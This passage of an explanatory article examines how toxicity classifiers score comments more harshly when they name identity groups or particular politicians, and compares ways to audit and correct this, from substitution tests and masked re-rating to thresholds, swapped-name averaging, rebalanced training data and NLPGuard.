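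With annotators' low-confidence judgments removed, 1,454 of the tweets counted as hostile. Of these, 182 attacked an MP's race, 119 gender and 41 religion, while the other 1,112 attacked none of the three. Female MPs received more gender-based hostility than male MPs. MPs from racial and religious minorities received more hostility than their colleagues, both overall and based on race and religion.

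These figures don't show how common abuse is. Pandya and colleagues ran an abuse classifier, then aimed to pick 17 hostile and 20 harmless tweets for each of five busy days per MP. This sampling keeps the share of hostile tweets close to half and hides much of the difference in volume between MPs, so what the tweets attack is more informative than how many are hostile.

Conservative MPs received more race-based hostility on average than Labour MPs, but seven of the nine Conservatives in the sample were non-white, compared with four of the eight Labour MPs. The sample therefore can't separate the effect of party from that of race.

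Earlier UK studies that Pandya and colleagues summarize linked abuse to an MP's prominence and identity and to events in Parliament. Hostile tweets in the new dataset often called for ministers to resign, and "johnsonout" was among the words typical of tweets about the Conservatives, who governed at the time. Labour has governed since July 2024, so a classifier trained on these tweets would have learned associations from a political situation that no longer exists.

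Real differences in abuse can still lead to unfair scores. Suppose 20% of comments naming one MP are toxic, and 5% of comments naming another. By the same calculation as for group words, a simple additive classifier that scores a comment 0.35 when it names the second MP would score the same comment 0.72 when it names the first. The difference would reflect the greater abuse the first MP receives, but the classifier would flag acceptable criticism of that MP and let through the same criticism of the other.

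Name effects can also distort research on abuse. *F*** You Biden* (2026) used Perspective scores and a rank-based test to compare replies to Democratic and Republican posts on X. Most posts and replies had low toxicity scores. When many texts have similar low scores, adding 0.03 to the score of every reply that contains a particular name can move those replies past many others in the ranking. If replies to the two parties mention different politicians, some of the measured difference could come from the names.

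Human labels avoid that error. *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021) used hand-labeled tweets from the 2020 US election and found hateful or offensive language in 12.9% of tweets by Trump supporters and 11.4% of tweets by Biden supporters. A classifier whose scores shift even slightly when a tweet contains either candidate's name could create or erase a 1.5-point gap.

### A test for politician names

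A practitioner can combine the best parts of these studies into one test. It needs politicians who differ in party but are otherwise similar, sentences that could be about any of them, and versions of those sentences without a real politician's name. The scores below are invented, and each stands for an average over many sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Neutral sentences | Critical sentences |
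|---|---|---|
| "The senator" | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Invented names | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Politician A | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Politician B | 0.05 | 0.38 |

In the critical sentences, using any name adds 0.04 to the toxicity score, and using A's name instead of an invented one adds another 0.18. A's score is 0.14 higher than B's. At a threshold of 0.5, a site would on average flag criticism of A but not the same criticism of B.

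A test with only neutral sentences would have missed the problem, because A's name raises their scores by just 0.01. Part of the contrast with the critical sentences comes from the scale, since the same shift in log-odds changes a score less when it is near zero. But a difference remains in log-odds, where A's name adds 0.19 to the neutral sentences and 0.74 to the critical ones, so this classifier reacts to the combination of A's name and criticism.

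A test for party bias should match politicians across parties by office, prominence, gender and ethnicity as far as possible, and include several from each party. With only one per party, a difference between parties could come from the individual politicians. The test should also include some little-known politicians, because one limited to party leaders would mainly measure the effect of fame. Invented names should match the real ones in gender and national origin.

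Neutral test sentences might say that the person spoke in a housing debate, and critical ones might say that the person broke a promise and should resign. Clearly abusive sentences will show whether the classifier detects abuse of one party's politicians more reliably than abuse of the other's. No sentence should mention an office, event, nickname or policy that fits only one person. Short comments from the site, with the names replaced, will show whether the result holds for real language.

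The number of sentences needed depends on how much the effect of swapping one name for another varies between sentences. If the standard deviation of that effect is *s* and the smallest difference worth finding is *d*, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 7.84 × *s*²/*d*² sentences. For *s* = 0.08 and *d* = 0.02, that is 125 sentences per pair of names. Halving *d* to 0.01 raises the number to about 500.

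**Number of politicians.** When comparing parties, using more sentences can't make up for having too few politicians. Suppose politicians' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.022, the figure Prabhakaran and colleagues found for names within a comment. The 95% interval for the difference between parties is then about ±0.02 with ten politicians per party and about ±0.01 with 40, however many sentences the tester uses. Good matching can narrow the interval further.

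The tester should report the average difference in scores and the share of sentences whose label changes at the site's threshold. The report should include results for each politician as well as party averages, because a large difference for one politician can disappear in the average.

The tester should rerun a fixed set of sentences and names whenever the provider updates the model. An unchanged classifier would give them the same scores, so any difference comes from the update. Because elections bring new names and change who holds power, the tester should also add new politicians after each one, to see how the classifier scores people who may rarely appear in its training data.

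## Whether a learned association is a prejudice

A substitution test can show that a classifier scores a comment as more toxic because it names a particular group or politician, but not where the classifier learned that association or whether it should be called a prejudice. The origin affects both that judgment and how to fix the problem. If the problem comes from how the comments were collected, for example, having new raters label them won't fix it.

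A high attribution on "Muslim" can have at least four sources:

- commenters really do abuse Muslims more often than other people
- the people who built the dataset collected comments in a way that exaggerated the abuse
- raters judged comments more harshly if they mentioned Muslims
- the language model behind the classifier already linked the word with hostility before anyone trained it to detect toxicity

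Several of these can operate at once, and the attribution looks the same whichever of them produced it.

### Real abuse or skewed collection

An auditor needs a labeled random sample of the site's comments to find out how often commenters abuse a group. If the group's name is as strongly linked with toxicity in that sample as in the training data, the dataset's builders did not create the link. If the link is much weaker in the sample, the way they collected comments is a likely cause of the stronger link in the training data.

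*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed how large the distortion can be. One of its six datasets, a widely used set of 16,165 tweets, came from a search for words likely to accompany abuse. It contained many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. The researchers trained a classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

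Identity terms and personal names had the same problem. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a set of Facebook posts, even common Arabic names such as "Azan" and "Nahid" were strongly associated with abuse.

A few prolific users can also distort a dataset. In the football example, one account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on these tweets may learn those users' favorite topics and phrases. Where usernames are available, an auditor should count how many different people wrote the toxic comments that contain a suspect word. This is especially useful for politicians' names, because one obsessive commenter can write most of the abuse aimed at a minor politician.

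An auditor who has no random sample can test the classifier on a dataset that someone else collected differently. Wiegand and colleagues found that the classifier trained on the football tweets had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on tweets from the same set but only about 61 on two larger datasets. One trained on tweets from a nearly random sample scored 87.3 on its own set and 84.7 on Wikipedia comments. A drop may have causes other than skewed collection, because datasets also differ in how they define abuse and in the kind of site they come from. A classifier trained on skewed data can also score well on a second dataset if both came from similar searches.

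### What raters bring to the labels

Raters can add an association of their own. In the clearest experiment, which concerns dialect, Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 labeled tweets for *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). The classifier wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in a dialect more typical of white Americans.

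To test the raters' part in this, three separate groups of crowd workers each judged the same 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweets. The second also saw each tweet's probable dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

| What the raters saw | Offensive to someone: yes | Offensive to me: yes |
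|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The text was the same in all three conditions, so the added information caused the difference. But the experiment can't show which ratings are right. The workers who saw only the tweet may have mistaken ordinary dialect for rudeness. Sap and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that the other workers held back because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white.

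In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the US rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires about their attitudes. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The higher people scored on it, the less racist they found posts that attacked Black people (correlation −0.57). Higher scorers also rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09). Based on the squared correlations, these beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in ratings for the attacks and less than 1% of the variation for the dialect. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect.

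These results suggest that prejudiced raters don't always lead a classifier to give group words high weights. When raters label attacks on Black people as harmless, the classifier learns a lower weight for "Black" and misses more abuse. A weight that is too high is more likely to come from raters who treat any mention of race as suspicious, or who are especially alert to attacks on the group.

Some of that alertness may come from people who have experienced the abuse themselves. According to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), raters who identify as gay label more content as hateful than other raters do, as do religious people, transgender women and older people. Teenagers and young adults label less. The study calls these tendencies overestimates and underestimates, but each is relative to other raters, who would be the ones in error if they missed a coded insult that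 gay raters recognized.

An auditor who has the individual ratings can therefore compare how raters of different ages, politics or group membership rated the same comments. If they disagree much more about comments that mention a group than about other comments, the weight on the group's name depends partly on who rated the comments. This comparison won't reveal a stereotype that all kinds of raters share.

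### Following stereotypes into a classifier

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for stereotypes in raters, in a finished dataset and in the classifiers trained on it. They started with 857 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each rated typical members of eight groups on an eight-point scale for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The groups were women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, African Americans, gay people, liberals and communists. The participants then decided which of 56 posts from the social network Gab were hate speech.

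Participants labeled 3% more posts about a group as hateful for each extra point of intelligence they attributed to it. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the increase is only about 23%. The other three traits, which the researchers averaged as "warmth", made no significant difference. People were apparently slightly more likely to object to attacks on groups they respected.

The finished dataset of 27,665 Gab posts, labeled by trained annotators, showed the opposite pattern. Posts about groups stereotyped as less competent were more likely to have a hate label. Here the researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated in English Wikipedia with 192 words for competence. They suggest that the reversal may reflect the annotators' backgrounds and training, since most were young, educated and liberal, and their training stressed the harm of hate speech to marginalized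 groups. Alternatively, Gab users may post more hate about these groups.

Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each on random selections of the posts. All three produced more false positives for groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The versions based on BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". False negatives followed no consistent pattern.

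The title claims more than these results establish. If Gab users attack the groups that society looks down on, a classifier that merely copied the frequency of hate in the posts would show the same correlation with stereotypes. The survey shows that raters' stereotypes affect their labels, but the effect was small and in the opposite direction to the one in the dataset.

### Re-rating with the word masked

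An auditor can test the raters more directly by hiding the group word. They replace "Muslims" with "[group]" in a random sample of comments, so that raters know a group is mentioned but not which one. New raters judge the masked comments, since the original raters might remember them.

The invented figures below combine this test with a comparison of collection methods. The gap is the difference in log-odds between comments that mention the group and those that don't, which is the weight a very simple classifier would learn.

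| Comments | Toxic if they mention the group | Toxic if they don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | 10% | 1.35 |
| Random sample from the site | 18% | 7% | 1.07 |
| Same random sample, group word masked | 14% | 7% | 0.77 |

In this example, skewed collection accounts for 0.28 of the gap (1.35 − 1.07). Raters' reactions to the word account for up to 0.30 (1.07 − 0.77). The remaining 0.77 reflects the other content of the comments, such as insults that raters recognize without knowing the target.

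The 0.30 is an upper limit on unfair harshness because some comments are abusive only when they are about a particular group. "Of course [group] would be good with money" is a puzzling remark, but it becomes an antisemitic stereotype if the missing word is "Jews". Someone has to read the comments whose labels changed and set such cases aside. The test also needs a fair number of comments. With 1,000 comments mentioning the group in each version, the 95% interval for the drop from 18% to 14% is roughly 1 to 7 percentage points.

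### Associations from pretraining

Most current classifiers start from a language model trained to predict words in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on comments labeled for toxicity. The model may have linked "Muslim" with violence before fine-tuning began.

An auditor can't directly compare attributions before and after fine-tuning a model such as BERT, because the final part, which produces the toxicity score, starts with random weights and gives no meaningful score to explain. One solution is to freeze the language model and train only this part, first on a small set of comments in which the group word is equally common in toxic and harmless examples. If the word still gets a high attribution, its frequency in the labels can't be the reason, and pretraining becomes the most likely cause. The auditor can then fine-tune the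 whole model on the real training data and see how much the attribution grows. A direct comparison is possible with a language model that classifies comments from a prompt.

Another option is to train a classifier on the same comments without any pretraining. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, one of which had no pretraining and used only weighted word counts. It too made more false positives for groups stereotyped as incompetent, so the labeled posts were enough to produce the pattern. The link between the stereotype and false positives was more than twice as strong in BERT (a coefficient of −0.23, against −0.09 for the word-count classifier). Pretraining may have strengthened it, but the two classifiers differ in too many other ways to be sure.

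*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in bias on two classification tasks to the fine-tuning data. However, changing the associations in those data sometimes altered the behavior of models without pretraining but not that of pretrained models. The first result suggests correcting the labeled comments, but the second suggests that a pretrained model may not respond to the correction.

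*Thesis Distillation* (2023) reports that word representations learned from sites known for racist and sexist posts, such as 4chan, were better for detecting hate speech than those learned from informational text. A model trained on text without insults can't easily recognize them, so some of the offensive associations learned in pretraining are useful to a toxicity classifier.

### What a weight on "gay" records

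A toxicity score predicts how readers will react to a comment. The word "gay" acquired a high toxicity weight because commenters used it in attacks, so the weight mostly reflects those commenters' hostility and doesn't show that the classifier is hostile to gay people. The weight also raises the scores of attacks on gay people, which makes them easier to catch, whereas a classifier hostile to gay people would be expected to let those comments pass.

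A classifier can be useful against abuse of a group and still make it harder for members of that group to speak. For example, someone who writes "as a gay man, I thought the minister's speech was pathetic" uses a word that the classifier has learned to associate with toxicity from other people's abuse. His comment may be removed while the same criticism from a straight man stays up. To avoid this, he has to leave out that he is gay or stop commenting.

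A higher weight on a group word does not always mean better protection for that group. In the BERT classifiers trained on Gab posts, "homosexual" had the highest false negative rate of any group word, at 49%. The word-level weight is a poor guide to how well the classifier recognizes actual attacks.

### Is it bias if nobody holds an attitude?

Many engineers would say that the classifier has only learned a frequency and has no beliefs or feelings about gay people. If developers change the proportion of toxic training comments that contain "gay" and retrain the classifier, the weight it gives the word changes too. This view usefully directs attention to the data, which developers can change, and it avoids accusing anyone of a motive they didn't have.

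A classifier whose scores match the real frequencies can still treat groups very unequally. Suppose it gives every comment a score of either 0.02 or 0.60, and for each group, 2% of the low-scoring comments and 60% of the high-scoring ones are toxic. If 20% of comments about one group are toxic, 31% of the comments about that group must have the high score. If 5% of comments about another group are toxic, 5.2% must have it. At a threshold of 0.5, the site then flags 15.5% of the harmless comments about the first group and 2.2% of those about the second. People who write harmless comments about the first group are seven times as likely to have them flagged, because a larger share of other people's comments about that group are toxic.

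This is an instance of a mathematical result that the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson discusses in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020). When groups differ in how often an outcome occurs and predictions are imperfect, scores can't be equally accurate for each group and also treat harmless cases the same across groups and harmful cases the same across groups. The frequency view can describe this conflict, but it offers no way to decide which kind of equality a site should give up.

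Johnson argues that a program without attitudes can be biased in much the way people are. In her example, an elderly academic named Jan has to join a video interview. One colleague helps because he believes elderly people are bad with computers. Another sincerely denies believing this but also assumes that Jan needs help, perhaps because Jan resembles people this colleague has known who did. The second colleague's bias lies in how she gets from Jan's age to that conclusion, and the stereotype need not be stored anywhere in her mind.

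A simple program can work the same way by comparing a new person with the five most similar people in its data and adopting the majority's label. Its code contains no rule that elderly people are bad with computers, yet it treats them as if it did. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit". The argument fits toxicity classifiers well, since they also have no rule against the word "gay". It also explains why inspecting the code or the programmers' intentions reveals so little.

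It also predicts that blocking a sensitive attribute often fails, because the program can use something correlated with it. A lender's program that can't use race may use zip codes, and a toxicity classifier could use "same-sex marriage" or an Arabic first name in the same way. Johnson warns that removing such stand-ins can reduce accuracy, but the football tweets show that this accuracy may not be worth keeping. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words, the F1 score on that dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7, but relying on those words had produced absurd results on other tweets.

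An obvious objection to Johnson is that her concept of bias is too broad. She means it to be morally neutral, and it includes the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, so calling a classifier biased in this sense doesn't imply that it does anything wrong. She also allows that human prejudice may essentially involve feelings, which would be an important difference. Another difference is that Jan's colleagues draw a conclusion about Jan, while a toxicity classifier scores a comment. This difference matters less once a site acts on the score, because deleting a comment affects the person who wrote it.

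Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that anyone who calls a system biased should state which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often treating bias as a performance problem. Papers also commonly measured something other than the concern they stated. About a fifth mentioned unfair access to resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

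They describe three possible harms from giving African American English high toxicity scores. The scores may reinforce the idea that the dialect is offensive, sites may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Each harm requires different evidence. For example, counting removed posts would help measure the second harm but would miss people who changed their language before posting.

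This approach has weaknesses too. People disagree about what counts as harm, and a company that defines it may choose a definition that excludes the harm its own classifier does. Auditors also have to find unequal treatment before they can ask whom it hurts, and a word-level audit can reveal it without a complete theory of harm. Blodgett and colleagues would answer that auditors otherwise tend to measure whatever is convenient, and lists of identity terms are convenient. For a practitioner, the sensible order is to measure the disparity, trace its sources and then state whom it harms. "Prejudice" is the least useful word for this, because it suggests a motive, which the evidence can't establish and the case for a repair doesn't require.

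### Whether the argument extends to politicians

Politicians as such are not a protected group. They seek power, and a site should let people criticize them harshly. A high weight on "gay" often affects people writing about themselves, but few people who mention a senator are senators. If a senator's name pushes critical comments over the threshold, the site removes criticism and the senator benefits, even though an audit may report the weight as "bias against Senator A".

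Uneven removal harms the critics who lose their comments and the readers who see a distorted debate. Suppose users post 10,000 critical but acceptable comments about each of two candidates, and the site removes 20% of those about A and 5% of those about B. A's share of the visible criticism falls from 50% to 46%. That shift is modest for readers, but A's critics lose 2,000 comments, four times as many as B's critics.

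All four sources can affect how a classifier treats politicians' names. Politicians differ in how much abuse they receive, and a dataset collected during a scandal will exaggerate the difference. Raters have political loyalties, and the survey of stereotypes and hate labels included liberals and communists among its eight groups. Pretraining may also contribute. In the sentiment tests by Elbouanani and colleagues, the models' political preferences largely disappeared when invented names replaced the real ones. Masking works particularly well for names because "[Name] lied about the budget" loses little of its meaning. If raters who see the name judge the comment more harshly than raters who don't, and the difference depends on the raters' own party, the labels are partisan.

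Abuse can drive people out of public life, so a site has good reason to look harder for threats and insults aimed at a heavily abused politician. This doesn't justify removing a complaint about the budget, which may happen if the classifier puts weight on the politician's name. When the politician is a woman or belongs to a minority, the concerns about group words apply too.

A slightly higher score for one obscure politician may be an accident of a few training comments. A consistent difference between parties is more worrying, even if it is small, because on a large site it affects every political discussion, including those just before an election.

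## Correcting the data, the input or the decision rule

Which correction a practitioner can use depends on what they can change. A site that rents a moderation service can change how it uses the scores and what text it submits. Changing what the classifier has learned requires the training data and the means to retrain it.

### Changing how a site uses the scores

Raising the threshold for all comments is the quickest remedy. It suits a site that deletes comments automatically and considers deleting a harmless comment worse than missing an insult. But the site will miss more abuse of every kind. An identity term that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds will also still push comments over the new threshold, though they will be different comments.

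A separate threshold for comments with the group word is more precise. In the additive classifier described earlier, the word added 0.88 to the log-odds, so a comment that would score 0.50 without it scores 0.71 with it. A threshold of 0.71 for comments with the word and 0.50 for all others gives the same decisions as removing the word's weight. In a neural network, the word's effect varies with context, so no single threshold cancels it in every comment. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) lists more elaborate methods, including one that gives disadvantaged groups the favorable label when the classifier is uncertain.

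Another option is to set each group's threshold so that error rates are equal. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains why the developers of a production system for detecting bullying and harassment decided against this. The groups in that paper are people who write posts, but the arguments also apply to groups that comments are about. Equal error rates require a more lenient threshold for the group with more abuse, so the most heavily attacked group would get the weakest protection.

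The rates also depend on comments unrelated to the problem. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 24 of 200 harmless comments about a group, or 12%. If users post another 200 holiday greetings that mention the group and the classifier flags none of them, the rate falls to 6%, although the classifier still flags the same 24 comments. Attackers could also exploit the rule by posting many crude attacks that the classifier easily catches. The group's false negative rate would fall, and the system would respond with a more lenient threshold that lets subtler attacks through.

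A separate threshold for comments containing a particular word makes sense only if a substitution test shows that the word shifts scores by a similar amount in many sentences. The site should base the threshold on that shift and then monitor how much abuse of the group the word refers to goes undetected. It also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes classifiers, as Perspective's users soon will.

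**Human review** suits a site that already employs moderators. Many systems send them the comments on which the classifier is uncertain, such as those scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) points out that this works only if the classifier's confidence is equally reliable for all groups. A spurious association can make a classifier confidently wrong. Such a system would not have sent moderators the sentence "Some people are gay", which the network scored at 0.98.

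The classifier's reliance on a listed word is a better trigger for review. The site can review a flagged comment if deleting the word brings the score below the threshold. Suppose a site flags 800 comments a day and 120 of them meet this condition. At 18 seconds each, roughly the average for the Snapchat moderators described earlier, reviewing them would take 36 minutes a day.

This rule catches only false positives, because attacks that score too low never reach a moderator. It can also delay comments that mention an identity group. Dixon and colleagues note that a site can avoid unequal delays by reviewing comments in batches and publishing each batch together.

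**Averaging over swaps.** A program can replace the name in a comment with each of several others, score every version and use the average as the comment's score. The scores below are invented.

| Name | "[Name] lied about the budget" | "You are another [Name]" |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Politician B | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Politician C | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Politician D | 0.40 | 0.13 |
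| Hitler | not tested | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the site would remove the budget comment only when it names A. The average score over the four politicians is 0.46, so if the site used the average, it would keep the comment whichever of them it names.

The second comment, "You are another Hitler", is an insult because of the name, and it scores 0.81. If the program treats Hitler as one more name to swap, the average score over all five versions is 0.29, and the site publishes the insult.

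Averaged scores can also be equal but wrong. The four "I hate" sentences about singers from Prabhakaran and colleagues average 0.78, so a site with a threshold of 0.75 would remove all four after averaging, instead of two without it. For group words, the average stays too high if the classifier scores every group on the list too high. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that replacing one religion with another barely changed Perspective's scores, perhaps because Perspective scored all references to religion as similarly toxic. Scoring a version that names no group helps to reveal this problem, as it does in a substitution test.

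Averaging scores across swapped names is most useful for politicians' names when retraining is impossible. With four names, the classifier must score each comment that contains one of them three more times. The method's main failure occurs when the name or group word is what makes the comment insulting. A safer variant sends the comment to a moderator if some versions score above the threshold and others below it. *When to Invoke* (2026) proposes a related method for language models, called FairToT, which measures how much toxicity scores vary with the group named and uses further prompts to refine the assessment.

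### Changing the text before scoring

Replacing every listed group word with a neutral tag such as "[GROUP]" also gives all groups the same score in the same sentence, and the classifier has to score the sentence only once. But it can hide real attacks. "Never let a Muslim fly a plane" smears Muslims as terrorists, while "Never let a Canadian fly a plane" is merely odd. With the tag, both become "Never let a [GROUP] fly a plane" and get the same score. Whatever threshold the site sets, it will either publish the smear or remove the odd remark as well.

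A classifier can also learn to treat the tag itself as toxic. The network that Garg and colleagues trained with a tag in place of identity terms gave the tag alone a score of 0.54, because the tag had replaced words that often occurred in toxic comments. This helps explain why the network gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.61. The tag made almost no difference for terms missing from the list. Swapping those terms changed the scores of harmless comments by 0.090 on average, compared with 0.091 in the original network.

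A classifier not trained on the tag may score it unpredictably. An ordinary word or phrase, such as "people" or "the senator", is safer if it scores low in harmless sentences.

Replacing words with tags works better for politicians' names than for group words, because a sentence such as "the senator lied about the budget" keeps most of its meaning without the name. The program should replace full names, surnames and nicknames, but leave names such as Hitler in place when a commenter uses them as insults. If group words are replaced, the practitioner should check whether the classifier misses more attacks than before, especially those that depend on a stereotype.

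If the moderator is a language model, the practitioner can also change its prompt. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that giving the model a clear definition of hate speech didn't correct a bias against women. They tested four language models on 421 sentence patterns, each filled in with seven different groups. All four models were more than 95% accurate overall, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

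The models' stated reasons suggest why they miss some attacks on women. In 22 of the 30 patterns where Hy4 missed the attack on women, it described the sentence as personal dislike, aimed at an individual, or otherwise not an attack on a protected group. When the same sentence was about another group, it cited that group's protected status.

Wang and Song then added a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women remained, and one model started missing more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention. Swapping the group named in each sentence would probably help more here. Hy4 had recognized these sentences as hateful when they named other groups, so a majority vote over the seven versions should catch many of the attacks it missed.

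### Adding, copying and reweighting training examples

A developer who can retrain the classifier can correct the imbalance that taught it the association. Dixon and colleagues did this by adding harmless texts that contained the affected words. For each word, the number needed is

texts to add = (toxic comments with the word / overall toxic share) − (all comments with the word)

In a training set of 127,820 comments, about 640 (0.5%) contained the word "gay". According to *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), 57.4% of these were toxic, or about 367. To bring that share down to 9.6%, the figure for all comments, a developer would have to add about 3,200 non-toxic texts containing "gay".

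Dixon and colleagues balanced each length range separately, because toxic comments tend to be shorter and their networks were sensitive to length. They added 4,620 texts, which enlarged the training set by 3.6%. The texts came from Wikipedia articles, so the researchers didn't need to have them all labeled. Raters checked 1,000 and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless. As a control, the researchers added 4,620 randomly chosen article texts instead. They trained each version of the network ten times.

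| Measure | Original | Random texts added | Balancing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of differences in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of differences in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The last two rows add up the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. With 50 terms, the sum for one network can't exceed 50, so the published figures probably cover all ten networks. If so, the average gap in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. Adding random texts brought no improvement, which suggests that the improvement came from balancing the data, not from adding more of it.

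Adding harmless encyclopedia articles that contain identity terms to the training data takes little work, and it is a good first choice when skewed collection caused the association. It often leaves some bias, as Borkan and colleagues found when they tested a later version of Perspective that Jigsaw had corrected this way. A likely reason is that encyclopedia articles are written differently from comments. A network may learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose and still score it as toxic in an argument, so harmless comments from the site itself are better where the developer can get them.

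Generated comments can fill the gap in the training data only if they vary enough. Reichert and colleagues generated theirs by paraphrasing, which produced too few kinds of positive context, and their best model still misjudged positive tweets about groups rare in the training data. To get more variety, *PersonaHate* (2026) has a language model write hate speech training data from the viewpoints of different invented people.

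**Swapped copies.** A developer can also copy each training comment, swap in a different identity term and keep the original label. This suits a dataset with few examples for some groups. Garg and colleagues found only a modest benefit. The average change in score after a swap fell from 0.140 to 0.127 on harmless comments but rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences. "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82 for toxicity. Penalizing score differences between swapped versions during training worked much better in the same experiment.

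Copying comments with the identity terms swapped spreads the toxic examples over all the groups, so identity terms as a class can remain linked with toxicity. It also produces wrong labels when the original term made the comment toxic, since "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight" but keeps its toxic label. Leaving out the copies of toxic comments avoids most of these labelling errors. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) uses a wider range of identity pairs and reports less bias with similar accuracy on two tasks.

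**Reweighting.** Instead of adding text, a developer can make some comments count more in training. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* takes this approach, treating the imbalance as a result of how the comments were selected. In a simple version, each comment gets the weight

weight = (share of all comments with its label) / (share of comments containing the word with its label)

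After weighting, a toxic comment containing "gay" counts as 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17 of a comment, and a harmless one counts as 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12 comments. This makes the weighted share of toxic comments among those containing "gay" 9.6%, the same as in the whole dataset.

Reweighting is a good choice when the data already contain many varied harmless examples of the word. It is risky for rare words. If a word appears in only ten comments and nine are toxic, the one harmless comment counts as nine, and so does any labeling mistake in it. Like added texts, the weights remove the word's association with toxicity even when it reflects real differences in abuse, so the developer should check whether the classifier misses more attacks on the group.

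### Hiding group words during training only

A developer can replace the real words with the tag in the training comments but keep the words in the new comments that the classifier scores. The classifier then learns to associate toxicity with the tag instead of the words, and the tag never appears in the comments it scores.

In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) compared this with deleting the words from the training comments. They separated neutral words for groups from slurs, which are legitimate evidence of hate, and changed only the neutral words. The table shows false positive rates for test comments that contain such words, and F1 scores for all test comments.

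| Source of comments | False positives, unchanged | False positives, words deleted | False positives, words tagged | F1, unchanged | F1, words tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Twitter | 11.0% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Gab | 31.4% | 21.5% | 13.6% | 71.3 | 69.7 |
| Stormfront | 15.7% | 15.3% | 9.9% | 78.3 | 76.4 |

Tagging reduced false positives more than deletion did on all four platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that after a deletion, the classifier may transfer the association to neighboring words. Tagging also helped when classifiers were applied to comments from other platforms. A classifier trained on Twitter wrongly flagged 40.2% of the relevant harmless comments on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Tagging reduced this to 11.6%, but F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1.

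This method suits a developer who has a good word list and whose main problem is false positives. The risk is lower accuracy on attacks, since F1 fell on three of the four platforms. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) reports less bias after masking the names of targeted communities, but warns that masking loses information.

### NLPGuard, from explanations to new training data

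All these methods need a list of words. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use word-level explanations to produce one. Their program takes a classifier, its training data and a set of unlabeled texts, and returns an altered training set. They tried it on an existing BERT-based Detoxify model trained on Wikipedia comments.

The first component, the explainer, computes attributions for every text that the classifier marks as toxic and ranks the words by their average attribution. Greco and colleagues kept the top 400 words. The lists from integrated gradients and SHAP had 307 words in common, but integrated gradients took about 0.2 seconds per text and SHAP about 30, so the researchers used integrated gradients from then on.

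The second component, the identifier, marks which of the 400 words refer to one of the nine characteristics protected by the UK Equality Act, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. People or a language model can do this. The table shows how many words each annotator marked and how well their choices agreed with those of two experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

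| Annotator | Protected words found | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 72 | 0.81 (with the second) |
| Second expert | 66 | 0.81 (with the first) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 | 0.67 and 0.56 |
| Crowd workers | 108 | 0.48 and 0.44 |
| Fixed list of 51 terms | 9 | low |

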